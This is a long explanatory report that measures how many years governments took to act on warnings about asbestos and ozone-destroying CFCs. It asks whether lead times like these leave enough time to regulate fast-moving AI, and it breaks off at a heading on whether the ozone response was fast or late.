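# How long societies take to act on warnings of technological risk, and whether AI progress leaves that long

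## What a warning-to-action lead time is and why it is compared with AI progress

A warning-to-action lead time is the number of years between a warning about a hazard and an action against it. The standard example is the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields the earth's surface from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs, in 1987, so the lead time was thirteen years. Ravishankara, Velders and colleagues (2021) call the protocol arguably the most successful global environmental treaty in history.

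People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) draw opposite conclusions from this figure. Some treat it as proof that societies do handle hard technological risks. The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, devoted a podcast episode, *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), to what the Montreal Protocol can teach people who worry about AI. Others worry that if action on one family of gases took thirteen years, rules for a technology that changes within months will come too late.

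Some writers believe that societies can control dangerous technologies but are concerned about the speed of AI. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) points out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and concludes that the world can build guardrails again, but also complains that control over AI is slipping faster than institutions can respond. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) cites the Montreal Protocol as evidence that swift action is sometimes possible, then describes AI as a fast-moving challenge on which there is no consensus. These views are compatible because a society may be able to control a technology, but not in the time it has.

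### The argument and its premises

Written out, the worried reading rests on three premises:

1. Societies that brought a hard technological risk under control needed a decade or more to do it.
2. Institutions have not become much faster since then.
3. AI may become dangerous sooner than that.

If all three hold, and governments respond to AI as they responded to earlier hazards, effective rules will arrive after the danger does.

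The first premise is a claim about history, which this report later tests against the chronologies of CFCs, nuclear weapons and leaded gasoline, and by comparing fast cases with slow ones. An average lead time taken from past successes is too short because it leaves out hazards that nobody has yet brought under control, such as climate change. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, scientists have known the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century, and it reached the policy agenda two to three decades after they had confirmed that the effect could be large. Relying on famous cases may also make the average too long, since less is written about hazards that regulators dealt with quickly, for example within two years.

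Testing the second premise requires a dated record of warnings and laws on AI, and a measurement of AI's pace against that of institutions. The early signs are mixed. Chesterman describes a global struggle to deal with the harms of social media after two decades of inaction, a slower response than the one to ozone depletion. Governments met quickly on AI, holding a safety summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, about a year after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared, and several set up AI safety institutes. But by 2025 the British and American institutes had new names, and that year's summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in its title. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey on the future of European AI policy, most experts thought robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade was highly desirable but considerably less probable.

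The third premise is a forecast, so it is tested using estimates of the time left under short and long forecasts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) decline to choose one forecast. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts that governments initiated at Bletchley Park, they consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically.

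A further quantity is missing from all three premises: the year in which the clock for AI started. Let *W* be the year of the warning, *L* the lead time, and *D* the year after which rules come too late to prevent the harm. Action comes in time only if

*W* + *L* < *D*.

If *L* is thirteen years, action is due in 2027 if the warning dates from 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on AI that escapes human control. It is due in 2036 if the warning dates from the Bletchley summit of 2023. The choice of *W* alone moves the date by nine years, most of a lead time. Any years between a law's adoption and its taking effect also belong on the left-hand side.

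### Frontier models, capabilities and transformative AI

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into predictions, text, images or actions. Developers train the model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model reproduces patterns in a very large dataset. As a result, Bengio and colleagues note, developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do.

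A *capability* is a task that a model can perform, and how well it performs it under given conditions. Examples include writing working software and finding security flaws in other people's software. Having a capability is different from causing harm with it, which makes AI warnings unlike the ozone warning. Molina and Rowland warned about a substance already in the air and a chemical reaction, while many AI warnings are about capabilities that future models may acquire. It can also be hard to tell when a capability has arrived, because models succeed at some difficult tasks while failing at easier ones, and good test results often overstate how useful a model is in practice.

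A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. This year's frontier model soon becomes an ordinary one, so a law on frontier models applies to a changing set of systems unless its drafters fix the threshold another way.

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, though forecasters' definitions vary. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its capabilities rather than its effect on society. It is a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. AGI could arrive years before transformative AI if companies and governments were slow to adopt it.

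Neither term means the same as "dangerous" in the third premise. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A model could pose that risk without transforming the economy. Transformative AI is still a common end point for estimates of the time left, because many people think the gravest risks come with it. In an interview with Transformer, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said "I really don't know" when discussing whether researchers will solve the alignment problem (making AI systems act as people intend) before transformative AI exists.

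### Months of progress and years of legislation

Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* that the capabilities of the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. A rule can therefore be out of date by the time it comes into force.

Their example is the computing threshold. Some rules place extra duties on a developer if training a model took more than a fixed amount of computation. This made sense while more training computation was the main route to a more capable model. Developers have since made large gains with inference-time scaling, which means letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. A model below the threshold may now perform like one above it. The rule can still be applied as written, but it may no longer pick out the models its drafters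 had in mind.

Even the scientists who only describe AI progress have had trouble keeping up with it. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, and by October its team had added a shorter interim update, saying the field was evolving too quickly for a single annual report (PR Newswire, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025).

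The contrast between months and years proves less than it seems to. Bengio and colleagues attach no figures to it, though elsewhere they report that by the end of 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. But we cannot tell from steady monthly improvement how many months remain before a dangerous capability appears, and a law that takes four years is fast enough if the danger is ten years away.

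Not every law needs rewriting for every new model. Chesterman argues that existing human rights norms and product liability law can deal with many of the harms, and that the real gap is the lack of red lines for AI that people could not control or contain. One expert in the European survey agreed that regulation lags behind innovation but called this an old argument and "not universally true", since regulation also sets expectations that new technologies have to meet. The mismatch in pace matters most for rules that depend on technical detail and for hazards that leave little chance to correct a mistake.

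### The Collingridge dilemma

Long lead times are only partly due to slow legislatures. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a difficulty that would remain even if legislatures were quick. Early on, a technology is easy to steer because few people depend on it, but nobody knows its effects well enough to say how to steer it. By the time the effects are plain, firms, workers and customers have arranged their affairs around it and resist change. Collingridge's best-known sentence begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", as quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), and goes on to say that once the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. Writers on technology policy often pair this Collingridge dilemma with the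 "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law, as in the blog post *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018).

Societies have controlled some technologies in time, so the dilemma is not literally true. *Social Control of Technological Risks* offers a more useful version, which separates two conditions for control, knowledge of the risk and the legal, political and managerial capacity to act on it. A new technology can do harm in a familiar way. For example, a new kind of engine still emits known pollutants, which regulators can measure and limit before they know everything about the engine. Even then, control often comes late, as it did with cars, which were cleaned up only after manufacturers had put millions of dirty ones on the road.

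CFCs and AI are different types of hard case. Chemists found that CFCs, which everyone had thought harmless, caused damage through a previously unknown mechanism, and by then industry relied on them. That discovery started a dispute, but it also gave regulators a narrow target. The article places AI among the weakly defined technologies, where one name covers many activities with different risks. A rule aimed at "AI" can easily restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones, or developers can avoid it by slightly changing their methods. Rules that apply only to frontier models are an attempt to narrow the target. On this account, the ozone figure could be too short for AI, because agreeing on what to limit is harder.

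Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act on AI too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Collingridge worried about losing control during the wait, and the evidence dilemma adds that the harm may also come then.

### The optimist's case

Optimists point to society's record of managing dangerous technologies, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risk, treats as a substantial reason for caution about predictions of disaster. Aviation, nuclear energy, medicine, finance and industrial engineering all developed standards, regulators and procedures for managing their hazards. Some of these successes came despite poor knowledge of the risks. Engineers in the 1970s could not calculate the risk of a reactor accident with any confidence,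 so they built in many layers of redundant safety. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the public received so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. At Chernobyl, where design, training and operation were all bad, about 35 people died soon after the accident, and some 4,000 deaths from cancer are projected.

Timing also supports the optimistic view, for two reasons. First, warnings about AI came early, while the technology was, in Collingridge's terms, still comparatively easy to steer. Researchers had formed an international committee on robot arms control by about 2009, a United Nations special rapporteur called for a moratorium on robotic and AI weapons in 2013, and Bostrom's book followed in 2014, all before ChatGPT brought the technology to a mass public. By contrast, chemists first made CFCs in 1928, 46 years before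 Molina and Rowland published their warning. Second, if the usual lead time is thirteen years, a good part of it has already passed.

Responses also speed up once people can see the harm. *The Success and Failure of the Montreal Protocol*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a slow start in which Norway, the United States and a few other countries acted alone, followed by a rush after scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Countries reached an agreement about two years later. An optimist can reasonably say that two years is the better guide to how quickly governments can act when frightened.

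This is a serious argument, and the thirteen-year figure alone does not refute it. But the two quick years depended on work done in the previous eleven, when scientists built up the evidence and governments agreed on a framework for monitoring and cooperation. Industry also dropped its opposition only after it had found substitutes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists clear scientific consensus, available alternatives and financial help for poorer countries among the conditions that made Montreal work, and adds that AI moves faster, involves more diverse actors and has more immediate effects on competition. Early warnings help only if somebody uses the extra time to do comparable groundwork.

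The speed-up also depends on harm that is visible, limited and early. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts control that lags and then catches up as a success only where nature can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage, as the ozone layer did. If AI first causes accidents that alarm people but do limited damage, the two years that action on CFCs took from 1985 may be a fair model. If the first unmistakable harm is irreversible, governments will have to act on the warning alone, so the lead time should be counted from the first warning, which for CFCs came in 1974.

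## Choosing the start and end dates of a lead time

Dating the warning about CFCs to 1974 is a choice. The preface to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) uses the same year, with the caveat that scientists may have missed important clues before then. Someone who wants a long or a short lead time can usually find dates that produce it. A fair comparison of hazards therefore requires deciding what kind of date to use before counting the years.

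### The European Environment Agency's method

The European Environment Agency, an EU body that supplies environmental information to governments, commissioned 14 case histories for its 2001 volume, on hazards that included asbestos, X-rays, CFCs and overfishing. It asked every author the same four questions: when the first credible scientific "early warning" of harm came, what regulators and others did or failed to do about it and when, what costs resulted and who bore them, and what later decision-makers could learn. In the introduction, the agency asks for conclusions that fit "the spirit of the times" and do not rely on hindsight. But it did not define "credible" in its questions, so the authors used their own judgement to date the warnings.

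"Action" had a broad meaning. The asbestos timeline includes American insurers' refusal to cover asbestos workers in 1918, but it also includes failures to act, such as when British officials in the 1910s considered the evidence too weak. The method therefore produces a dated history from which a reader can calculate several lead times.

Most of the authors had taken part in the histories they wrote, as the agency pointed out to readers. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs, had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, and Peter Infante, who wrote on benzene, had carried out the first study to follow a group of exposed workers over time. Such authors know the evidence very well, but someone who has spent years trying to convince others of a hazard may find the early evidence clearer than it looked at the time. For a second volume, also called *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the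 agency used seven questions and asked outside experts to review the case studies. In *More or less precaution?* (2013), David Gee, who worked on both volumes, counts 34 case studies, only five of which describe precautionary action.

This report sorts the agency's warnings and actions into the six grades below so that lead times for different hazards measure the same thing. The agency did not grade them itself.

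### Three possible starts

A *plausible warning* is a reasoned, specific statement of a hazard by a qualified source, made before anyone has measured the harm. It marks the earliest that a careful government could have acted. This date matters most when the harm is irreversible. But plausible warnings are common and some are wrong, so no government can act on all of them. The date also depends on who counts as qualified.

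A *confirmed warning* is one that an independent or official scientific body has endorsed. Confirmation is easy to date because committees publish reports, and after it officials can no longer say that the claim came from a lone scientist. However, the inquiry is part of the government's response, so a government that delays its inquiry by ten years shortens its measured lead time by ten years.

Authorities can also act on a warning before scientists confirm it. In 1849 the physician John Snow published a pamphlet arguing that dirty water spread cholera, a theory the Royal College of Physicians rejected. In 1854 he traced cholera deaths in central London to a water pump in Broad Street, and the authorities removed the pump's handle the day after he recommended it. Robert Koch did not announce the discovery of the cholera bacterium until 1884. The lead time is five years if it starts with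 Snow's pamphlet, and minus thirty years if it starts with Koch's announcement.

*Observed harm* is the predicted damage, measured in the world. A lead time that starts here shows how institutions respond to evidence that is hard to dispute, and they can respond quickly. *Lessons from health hazards*, the first part of the 2013 volume, dates the early warnings about the pesticide DBCP from 1961. Factory workers discovered in 1977 that it had made them sterile, and measures to reduce exposure in the factories began that year. The lead time is 16 years if it starts at the warning and less than one if it starts at the harm. According to Gee, four to seven cases of illness were enough for regulators to act on DBCP and two other chemicals.

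This start date works badly for slow diseases. When an illness takes decades to develop, today's patients reflect conditions from decades ago. A manufacturer can say that the factory is cleaner now, and nobody can check this for another 20 to 40 years.

### Three possible ends

A *first restriction* is the first legal limit that constrains a substantial part of the hazard in one jurisdiction. It shows that a political system can act and gives other countries a model, though they may be slow to copy it. The United States banned the hormone DES as a growth promoter for beef cattle in the 1970s, and the EU followed in 1987.

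A *binding agreement* is a law or treaty that covers most producers of the hazard. Its date is the more useful end date when pollution crosses borders or producers can move abroad. But governments may find it easiest to agree on a limit that requires little change from anyone.

An *adequate limit* is a rule strict enough to stop the hazard from growing, if people obey it. People at risk care most about when such a limit arrives, but that date is the hardest to determine, because later science may show that a limit was too loose. In 1969 Britain introduced a limit on asbestos dust in factories that took no account of cancer. The epidemiologist Julian Peto told a government inquiry in the 1970s that, even leaving cancer aside, one in ten workers exposed at the permitted level would develop asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs.

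### How much evidence justifies action

To choose a start date is also to take a view on how much evidence a government needs before it acts. In a lecture, Gee (2012), in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings about Environment & Health Hazards*, listed levels of proof that courts, regulators and scientific bodies already use. From strongest to weakest, they include:

| Level of proof | Where it applies |
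|---|---|
| Beyond all reasonable doubt | Criminal law; scientific proof of a cause |
| Reasonable certainty | The UN climate panel's findings in 2007 |
| Balance of probabilities | Civil law; the climate panel's findings in 2001 |
| Strong possibility | The World Health Organization's cancer agency on mobile-phone radiation, 2011 |
| Reasonable grounds for concern | The European Commission's guidance on precaution |
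| Scientific suspicion of risk | Swedish chemicals law of the 1970s |

The right level of evidence depends on the decision. In a 1965 lecture on environment and disease, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill argued for "differential standards before we convict". Relatively slight evidence would justify withdrawing a drug that women take in pregnancy. Removing a probably carcinogenic oil from a workplace would take fair evidence, and telling people what to smoke, burn or eat would take very strong evidence. The standard rises with the harm that acting in error would do. According to *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, epidemiologists cite the lecture almost exclusively for its list of signs that an association is causal, and overlook what it teaches about making decisions.

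The European Environment Agency reached a similar position in 2001. It wanted the level of proof required to depend on the size of the possible harm, the claimed benefits, the alternatives, and the consequences of being wrong in either direction. By 2013 it was arguing that these consequences are often unequal. It reasoned that a government can cancel a needless precaution once research has cleared the technology, losing only some years of benefits, whereas ignoring a correct warning may do permanent damage. This is a good argument for acting on weak evidence when the measure is cheap and easy to reverse, but it is less persuasive when the measure itself can do lasting harm.

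### Asbestos as a worked example

Asbestos is a heat-resistant mineral that manufacturers put into insulation, brake linings and many other products. Its dust causes asbestosis, lung cancer and mesothelioma, a rare and usually fatal cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Gee and Greenberg's history, *Asbestos* (2001), begins with an 1898 report by Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector. She wrote that the dust was injuring workers and that its particles were sharp and jagged, like glass, under a microscope.

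Deane's report fits the definition of a plausible warning imperfectly. She was not a scientist, and doctors had already blamed the work for individual cases of lung disease. But she named the substance, the harm and a likely mechanism, and nobody had yet measured how common the disease was. Gee and Greenberg consider her a competent observer and note that officials ignored such reports rather than refuting them.

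Two government inspectors, Merewether and Price, confirmed the warning in 1930 with a study of 363 asbestos workers. A quarter of them had asbestosis, as did two thirds of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. The study was also the first to measure the disease across a workforce, so 1930 is the date of both the confirmed warning and the observed harm. Britain issued the world's first rules on factory dust in 1931.

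The dates for the cancers caused by asbestos are later. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at one English asbestos factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa published a study of 47 people with mesothelioma. All but two had come into contact with asbestos, some of them as children playing on waste dumps. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993, and Britain's ban took effect in 1999. The EU adopted a ban the same year but gave its members until 2005 to apply it.

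The lead times in years are:

| Start | British dust rules, 1931 | Dutch ban, 1993 | EU ban adopted, 1999 | EU deadline, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deane's report, 1898 | 33 | 95 | 101 | 107 |
| Government study of asbestosis, 1930 | 1 | 63 | 69 | 75 |
| Doll on lung cancer, 1955 | – | 38 | 44 | 50 |
| South African study of mesothelioma, 1960 | – | 33 | 39 | 45 |

The lead time from Deane's report is 33 years to the first rules and 101 years to the EU ban. Britain acted within a year of the government's own study, but counting from that study understates the delay, because the government published it 32 years after Deane's warning. The 101-year figure overstates the delay, because it pairs the weakest evidence with the most drastic measure. In 1898, an inspector's report was a good reason to ventilate workshops but a poor reason to ban a material that people valued for preventing deaths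 in fires. Nobody then knew of the cancers that later justified a ban. The studies of 1955 and 1960 are fairer starting points for the bans of the 1990s, and they give lead times of 33 to 44 years.

Even the EU ban is not a binding agreement in the strict sense, because it left out most producers. The world still mined about two million tonnes of asbestos in 1998, while the EU had imported only 100,000 tonnes in 1993. By 2020 at least 67 countries had banned asbestos entirely or almost entirely, according to Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.*, which leaves well over a hundred that had not. For the world, asbestos is therefore a censored case, meaning effective action has not yet come, so we know only a minimum lead time. As of 2026, that minimum is 128 years, counted from Deane's report.

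The Dutch government expected 52,600 asbestos victims between 1969 and 2030. A 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands calculated that a ban in 1965, once experts had accepted the evidence on mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of them, or roughly 1,200 for each of the 28 years of delay. The other 18,600 would have fallen ill anyway, most of them presumably from dust they had breathed in by then.

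The estimate comes from a campaigning organisation and assumes that people would have obeyed the ban and had safe substitutes. Substitutes for most uses did exist by the 1970s. The total is 52,600 "victims" in Gee and Greenberg but 56,000 deaths in Gee's 2012 lecture. The figure is best read as a sign that the delay accounted for more than half of the harm.

### How dating goes wrong

Hindsight makes some warnings look clearer than they were. In 1933 Merewether wrote that evidence from 1910 and 1911, including experiments on rats, had given reasonable grounds to suspect asbestos dust. But the officials who reviewed the matter in 1912 and 1917 had thought the evidence insufficient for further action. In 1967 *The Lancet* argued that it would be "ludicrous" to outlaw asbestos in all circumstances. One remedy is to compare a warning with others of the same age and quality. Deane listed asbestos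 work among four dusty trades under observation in 1898, and following up only asbestos would not show whether she was right about the other three.

Vague warnings also make the start date hard to choose. In its 2001 introduction, the European Environment Agency quotes Albert Schweitzer's prediction that mankind "will end up destroying the earth". Counting this as a warning about CFCs could add years to the ozone lead time, but it could equally be a warning about nuclear war or overfishing. A warning, including one about AI, should set the start date only if it names a cause and a harm, so that later events could show it to be wrong.

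People often choose the end date by when a rule was signed rather than when it had an effect. Britain had asbestos rules from 1931, but the authorities brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969. The rules also covered only parts of the manufacturing process, although insulation workers and others who used asbestos products faced greater risks. If the lead time ends when a restriction has a practical effect, the end date is arguably 1969 rather than 1931, and the lead time from Deane's report is 71 years instead of 33.

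Laws can also come after much of the change they require has already happened. Asbestos imports to what became the EU fell from over 800,000 tonnes a year in 1980 to 100,000 in 1993, six years before the EU ban. When a British committee recommended a ban on blue asbestos in 1979, industry had already withdrawn it. Ending the lead time at the date of a ban may therefore make a society look slower than it was. Checking actual production or use will catch both kinds of error.

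### False alarms

The 2001 volume covered only hazards that turned out to be real, so it could not show how often early warnings are wrong. The agency had looked for examples of needless precaution and asked industry representatives for some. They pointed to an American publication with about 25 cases, but did not submit the strongest half dozen when invited to.

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner filled the gap in the 2013 volume. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to collect 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. Four cases met this test: a programme to vaccinate Americans against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, official reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a decision to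 plant extra corn against a crop disease in 1971. Of the rest, they judged 28 to be real risks and 32 to be undecided. In 11 cases regulators had never acted. The remaining 13 involved other risks that the critics had left out, or a choice between two risks.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. A critic writing for Cambridge Network, a British business organisation, objected to their definition, which counts a case as a false alarm only if regulators acted and scientists are highly confident that the risk is low. The objection has merit because confidence in safety is hard to obtain. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. If all 32 undecided cases proved to be false alarms, the count would rise from four to 36, or 41% of the sample. Hansen and Tickner also admit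 that others might classify some cases differently. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox debated an earlier version of the work with them in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2007.

The review is also of limited use for lead times because it counts mistaken regulations, while the choice of start date depends on how often warnings are mistaken. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper suggesting a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies found no such link, and most of the paper's authors later withdrew their support for its findings. Hansen and Tickner exclude the case because no regulator restricted the vaccine. But doctors had made a specific claim in a respected journal, and in 1998 it would probably have passed as a plausible warning. Such mistakes are the main reason to give the date of a confirmed warning as well as the date of a plausible one.

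A list of only real hazards makes the average lead time too long, because it leaves out quick responses to false alarms. Swine flu broke out among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey in late January 1976, and on 24 March, about two months later, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole American population. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme after about 40 million vaccinations because of reports linking the vaccine to a rare, sometimes fatal neurological disease. Those deaths suggest that cancelling a mistaken precaution doesn't always undo its harm.

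## Measuring the ozone case from the 1974 hypothesis to the 1987 treaty

The ozone case is easier to date than asbestos because the main warning and the treaty each have an exact date, and the hazard came from a small family of gases that companies produced and sold by the tonne. But the thirteen years from warning to treaty is only one of several ways to measure the lead time, and writers who agree on the dates still disagree about whether governments acted quickly.

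### How CFCs destroy ozone

An ozone molecule contains three oxygen atoms (O₃), while ordinary oxygen has two (O₂). About 90% of the world's ozone lies in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres above the ground. According to *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (2022), by the treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel, all the ozone in the atmosphere would form a layer only three millimetres thick if gathered at the earth's surface.

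CFCs reach the stratosphere because of the same stability that made them attractive to manufacturers. They barely react with other substances or dissolve in water, so nothing near the ground breaks them down and rain does not wash them out. The damage then happens in four steps:

1. Over several years, air movements carry the CFCs up into the stratosphere.
2. At heights of roughly 20 to 40 kilometres, strong ultraviolet light splits the CFC molecules and releases chlorine atoms.
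3. A chlorine atom reacts with an ozone molecule, producing chlorine monoxide and ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide reacts with a single oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom can then repeat steps 3 and 4 because it is a catalyst, a substance that drives a reaction without being used up. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere, according to *What are the chlorine and bromine reactions that destroy stratospheric ozone?*, an explanation from NOAA, the American agency for oceans and atmosphere. This is why gases from spray cans and refrigerators could damage a layer that surrounds the whole planet.

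Molina and Rowland based their 1974 calculations only on reactions between gases, and they pointed out that scientists knew almost nothing about how chlorine might react on solid particles in the stratosphere. Such reactions occur on clouds that form in the polar stratosphere in winter, and they produce large amounts of chlorine monoxide. When sunlight returns in spring, a faster cycle begins in which chlorine monoxide molecules react with each other, and the polar stratosphere can lose 2 to 3% of its ozone per day. The models governments relied on in 1987 did not predict this loss.

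### From the warning to the aerosol bans

Other scientists had found parts of the argument before 1974. James Lovelock reported in 1971 that CFCs were building up in the atmosphere. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying the exhaust of NASA rockets, proposed that chlorine could destroy ozone in a chain reaction, but scientists thought the stratosphere contained very little free chlorine. Molina and Rowland showed that CFCs would supply a large amount. They named the substance, the mechanism and the harm before anyone had measured any ozone loss, so their June 1974 paper is the plausible warning.

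When the 1974 hypothesis appeared, scientists also suspected that nitrogen oxides from supersonic aircraft would thin the ozone layer, a threat that later proved unfounded, according to the French atmospheric scientist Mégie (2006) in *From Stratospheric Ozone to Climate Change*. Governments in 1974 therefore had one correct warning and one mistaken one, and no sure way to tell which was which.

The paper at first drew little reaction from the public or policymakers (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021, *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*). That changed after Molina and Rowland called in September for an end to CFCs in products such as hairspray and deodorant. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues) gives a timeline of what followed. An environmental group petitioned for a federal ban in November. In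 February 1975 an episode of the popular television comedy *All in the Family* featured the threat. In June Oregon banned CFC sprays starting in 1977, and the manufacturer S. C. Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs in its own sprays.

The confirmed warning dates from 1976, when the US National Academy of Sciences reported that the hypothesis was scientifically credible. That October the Food and Drug Administration proposed to phase out CFC sprays. Its head, Alexander Schmidt, called it a case of "negligible benefit measured against possible catastrophic risk" (quoted in Morris, *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*). In 1977 Congress set a low standard of proof for further rules by letting the Environmental Protection Agency regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health.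 The United States banned CFCs in most sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans at about the same time.

The American ban counts here as the first restriction because it affected a substantial part of the hazard, which Oregon's law could not do alone. Cosmetic and convenience sprays accounted for about 58% of CFC sales in 1976. Morris dates the ban to 1976, the year it was proposed, which would cut the lead time from four years to two. Consumers moved faster than either date suggests, since Andersen and colleagues describe a boycott so successful that manufacturers had switched to replacements before governments imposed their bans.

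### The stall and the ozone hole

Governments then went nine years without agreeing on another major limit. Emissions stayed level from 1975 to 1984 because producers made up for lost spray sales by promoting new uses, such as cleaning electronic parts. Level emissions probably made the problem look less urgent than it was.

The science was also unsettled. Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, told a US Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that the models gave different and sometimes contradictory predictions each time scientists refined them. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in industrial countries live. In 1981 the environmental lawyer Alan Miller warned a Senate committee against waiting ten years.

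International talks on a framework treaty began in 1982. In 1983 the United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland proposed a worldwide ban on non-essential CFC sprays, which most of them had already imposed at home. The European Community, whose chemical companies were major producers, was the main opponent of controls. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore committed governments to research, monitoring and cooperation, but set no limits on CFCs. The lack of limits disappointed many people, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, but the convention gave governments a framework to which they could add a protocol with limits.

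In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from Halley Bay showing that ozone in early spring was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. In 1984 the Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi had reported unusually low ozone at another Antarctic station, but few people had noticed.

The discovery could have come earlier. The British team hesitated to publish because the figures seemed unbelievable. Data from American and Japanese satellites had not revealed the losses because engineers had programmed the computers to reject readings so far below what the models predicted. The springtime ozone losses had apparently accelerated from 1979, and scientists took about six years to believe their instruments. The date of observed harm therefore depends partly on when scientists accept what they measure.

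### Montreal, London and Copenhagen

Formal negotiations on limits opened in December 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It covered five CFCs and three halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their production and consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve them by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries, which accounted for less than 5% of CFC use in the 1970s, had ten extra years to comply. The treaty came into force on 1 January 1989.

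The 1987 treaty was a binding agreement, since it covered the main producers, but its limit was inadequate. Mégie calls it "half a solution" and calculates that the world could emit about 200,000 tonnes a year without pushing stratospheric chlorine above the level at which the ozone hole had appeared. Production in 1987 was about a million tonnes, so governments needed to cut it by 80%. The treaty's 50% cut left 500,000 tonnes a year, two and a half times the sustainable amount. Even if every country had complied, chlorine would have kept accumulating, only more slowly.

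In London in June 1990, industrial countries agreed to stop producing CFCs by 2000. Governments also added other chemicals to the treaty, including the solvents methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride, and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved industrial countries' CFC deadline from 2000 to 1996 and added hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes that do less damage to ozone but still contain chlorine.

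The adequate limit dates from 1990 if a promise to end CFC production is enough, and from 1992 if the rules must also cover the main substitutes. Mégie prefers the later date because he says the decision to stop CFC emissions completely was made in Copenhagen in 1992.

### The lead times

The table gives the lead times in years. A negative number means that the action came before the event in the left-hand column.

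| Start | US spray ban, 1978 | Montreal signed, 1987 | Montreal in force, 1989 | Adequate limit, 1990–1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible warning, 1974 | 4 | 13 | 15 | 16–18 |
| Confirmed warning, 1976 | 2 | 11 | 13 | 14–16 |
| Ozone hole reported, 1985 | −7 | 2 | 4 | 5–7 |
| CFCs proved responsible, 1988 | −10 | −1 | 1 | 2–4 |

The last row refers to the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists whose report NASA and NOAA released in March 1988. The panel established that CFCs and halons had caused the Antarctic losses. It also found that ozone over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere had fallen by small but significant amounts between 1969 and 1986.

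This second finding complicates the popular claim that governments needed only two years to act once they could see the harm. Molina and Rowland had predicted a gradual, global loss of ozone. The hole was sudden, seasonal and confined to Antarctica, and no model had forecast it. Scientists did not establish the global loss until 1988. If only the predicted damage counts as observed harm, governments signed the treaty six months before the harm was observed, and what they took two years to respond to was a frightening hole that nobody could yet explain.

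### Whether the response was fast or late

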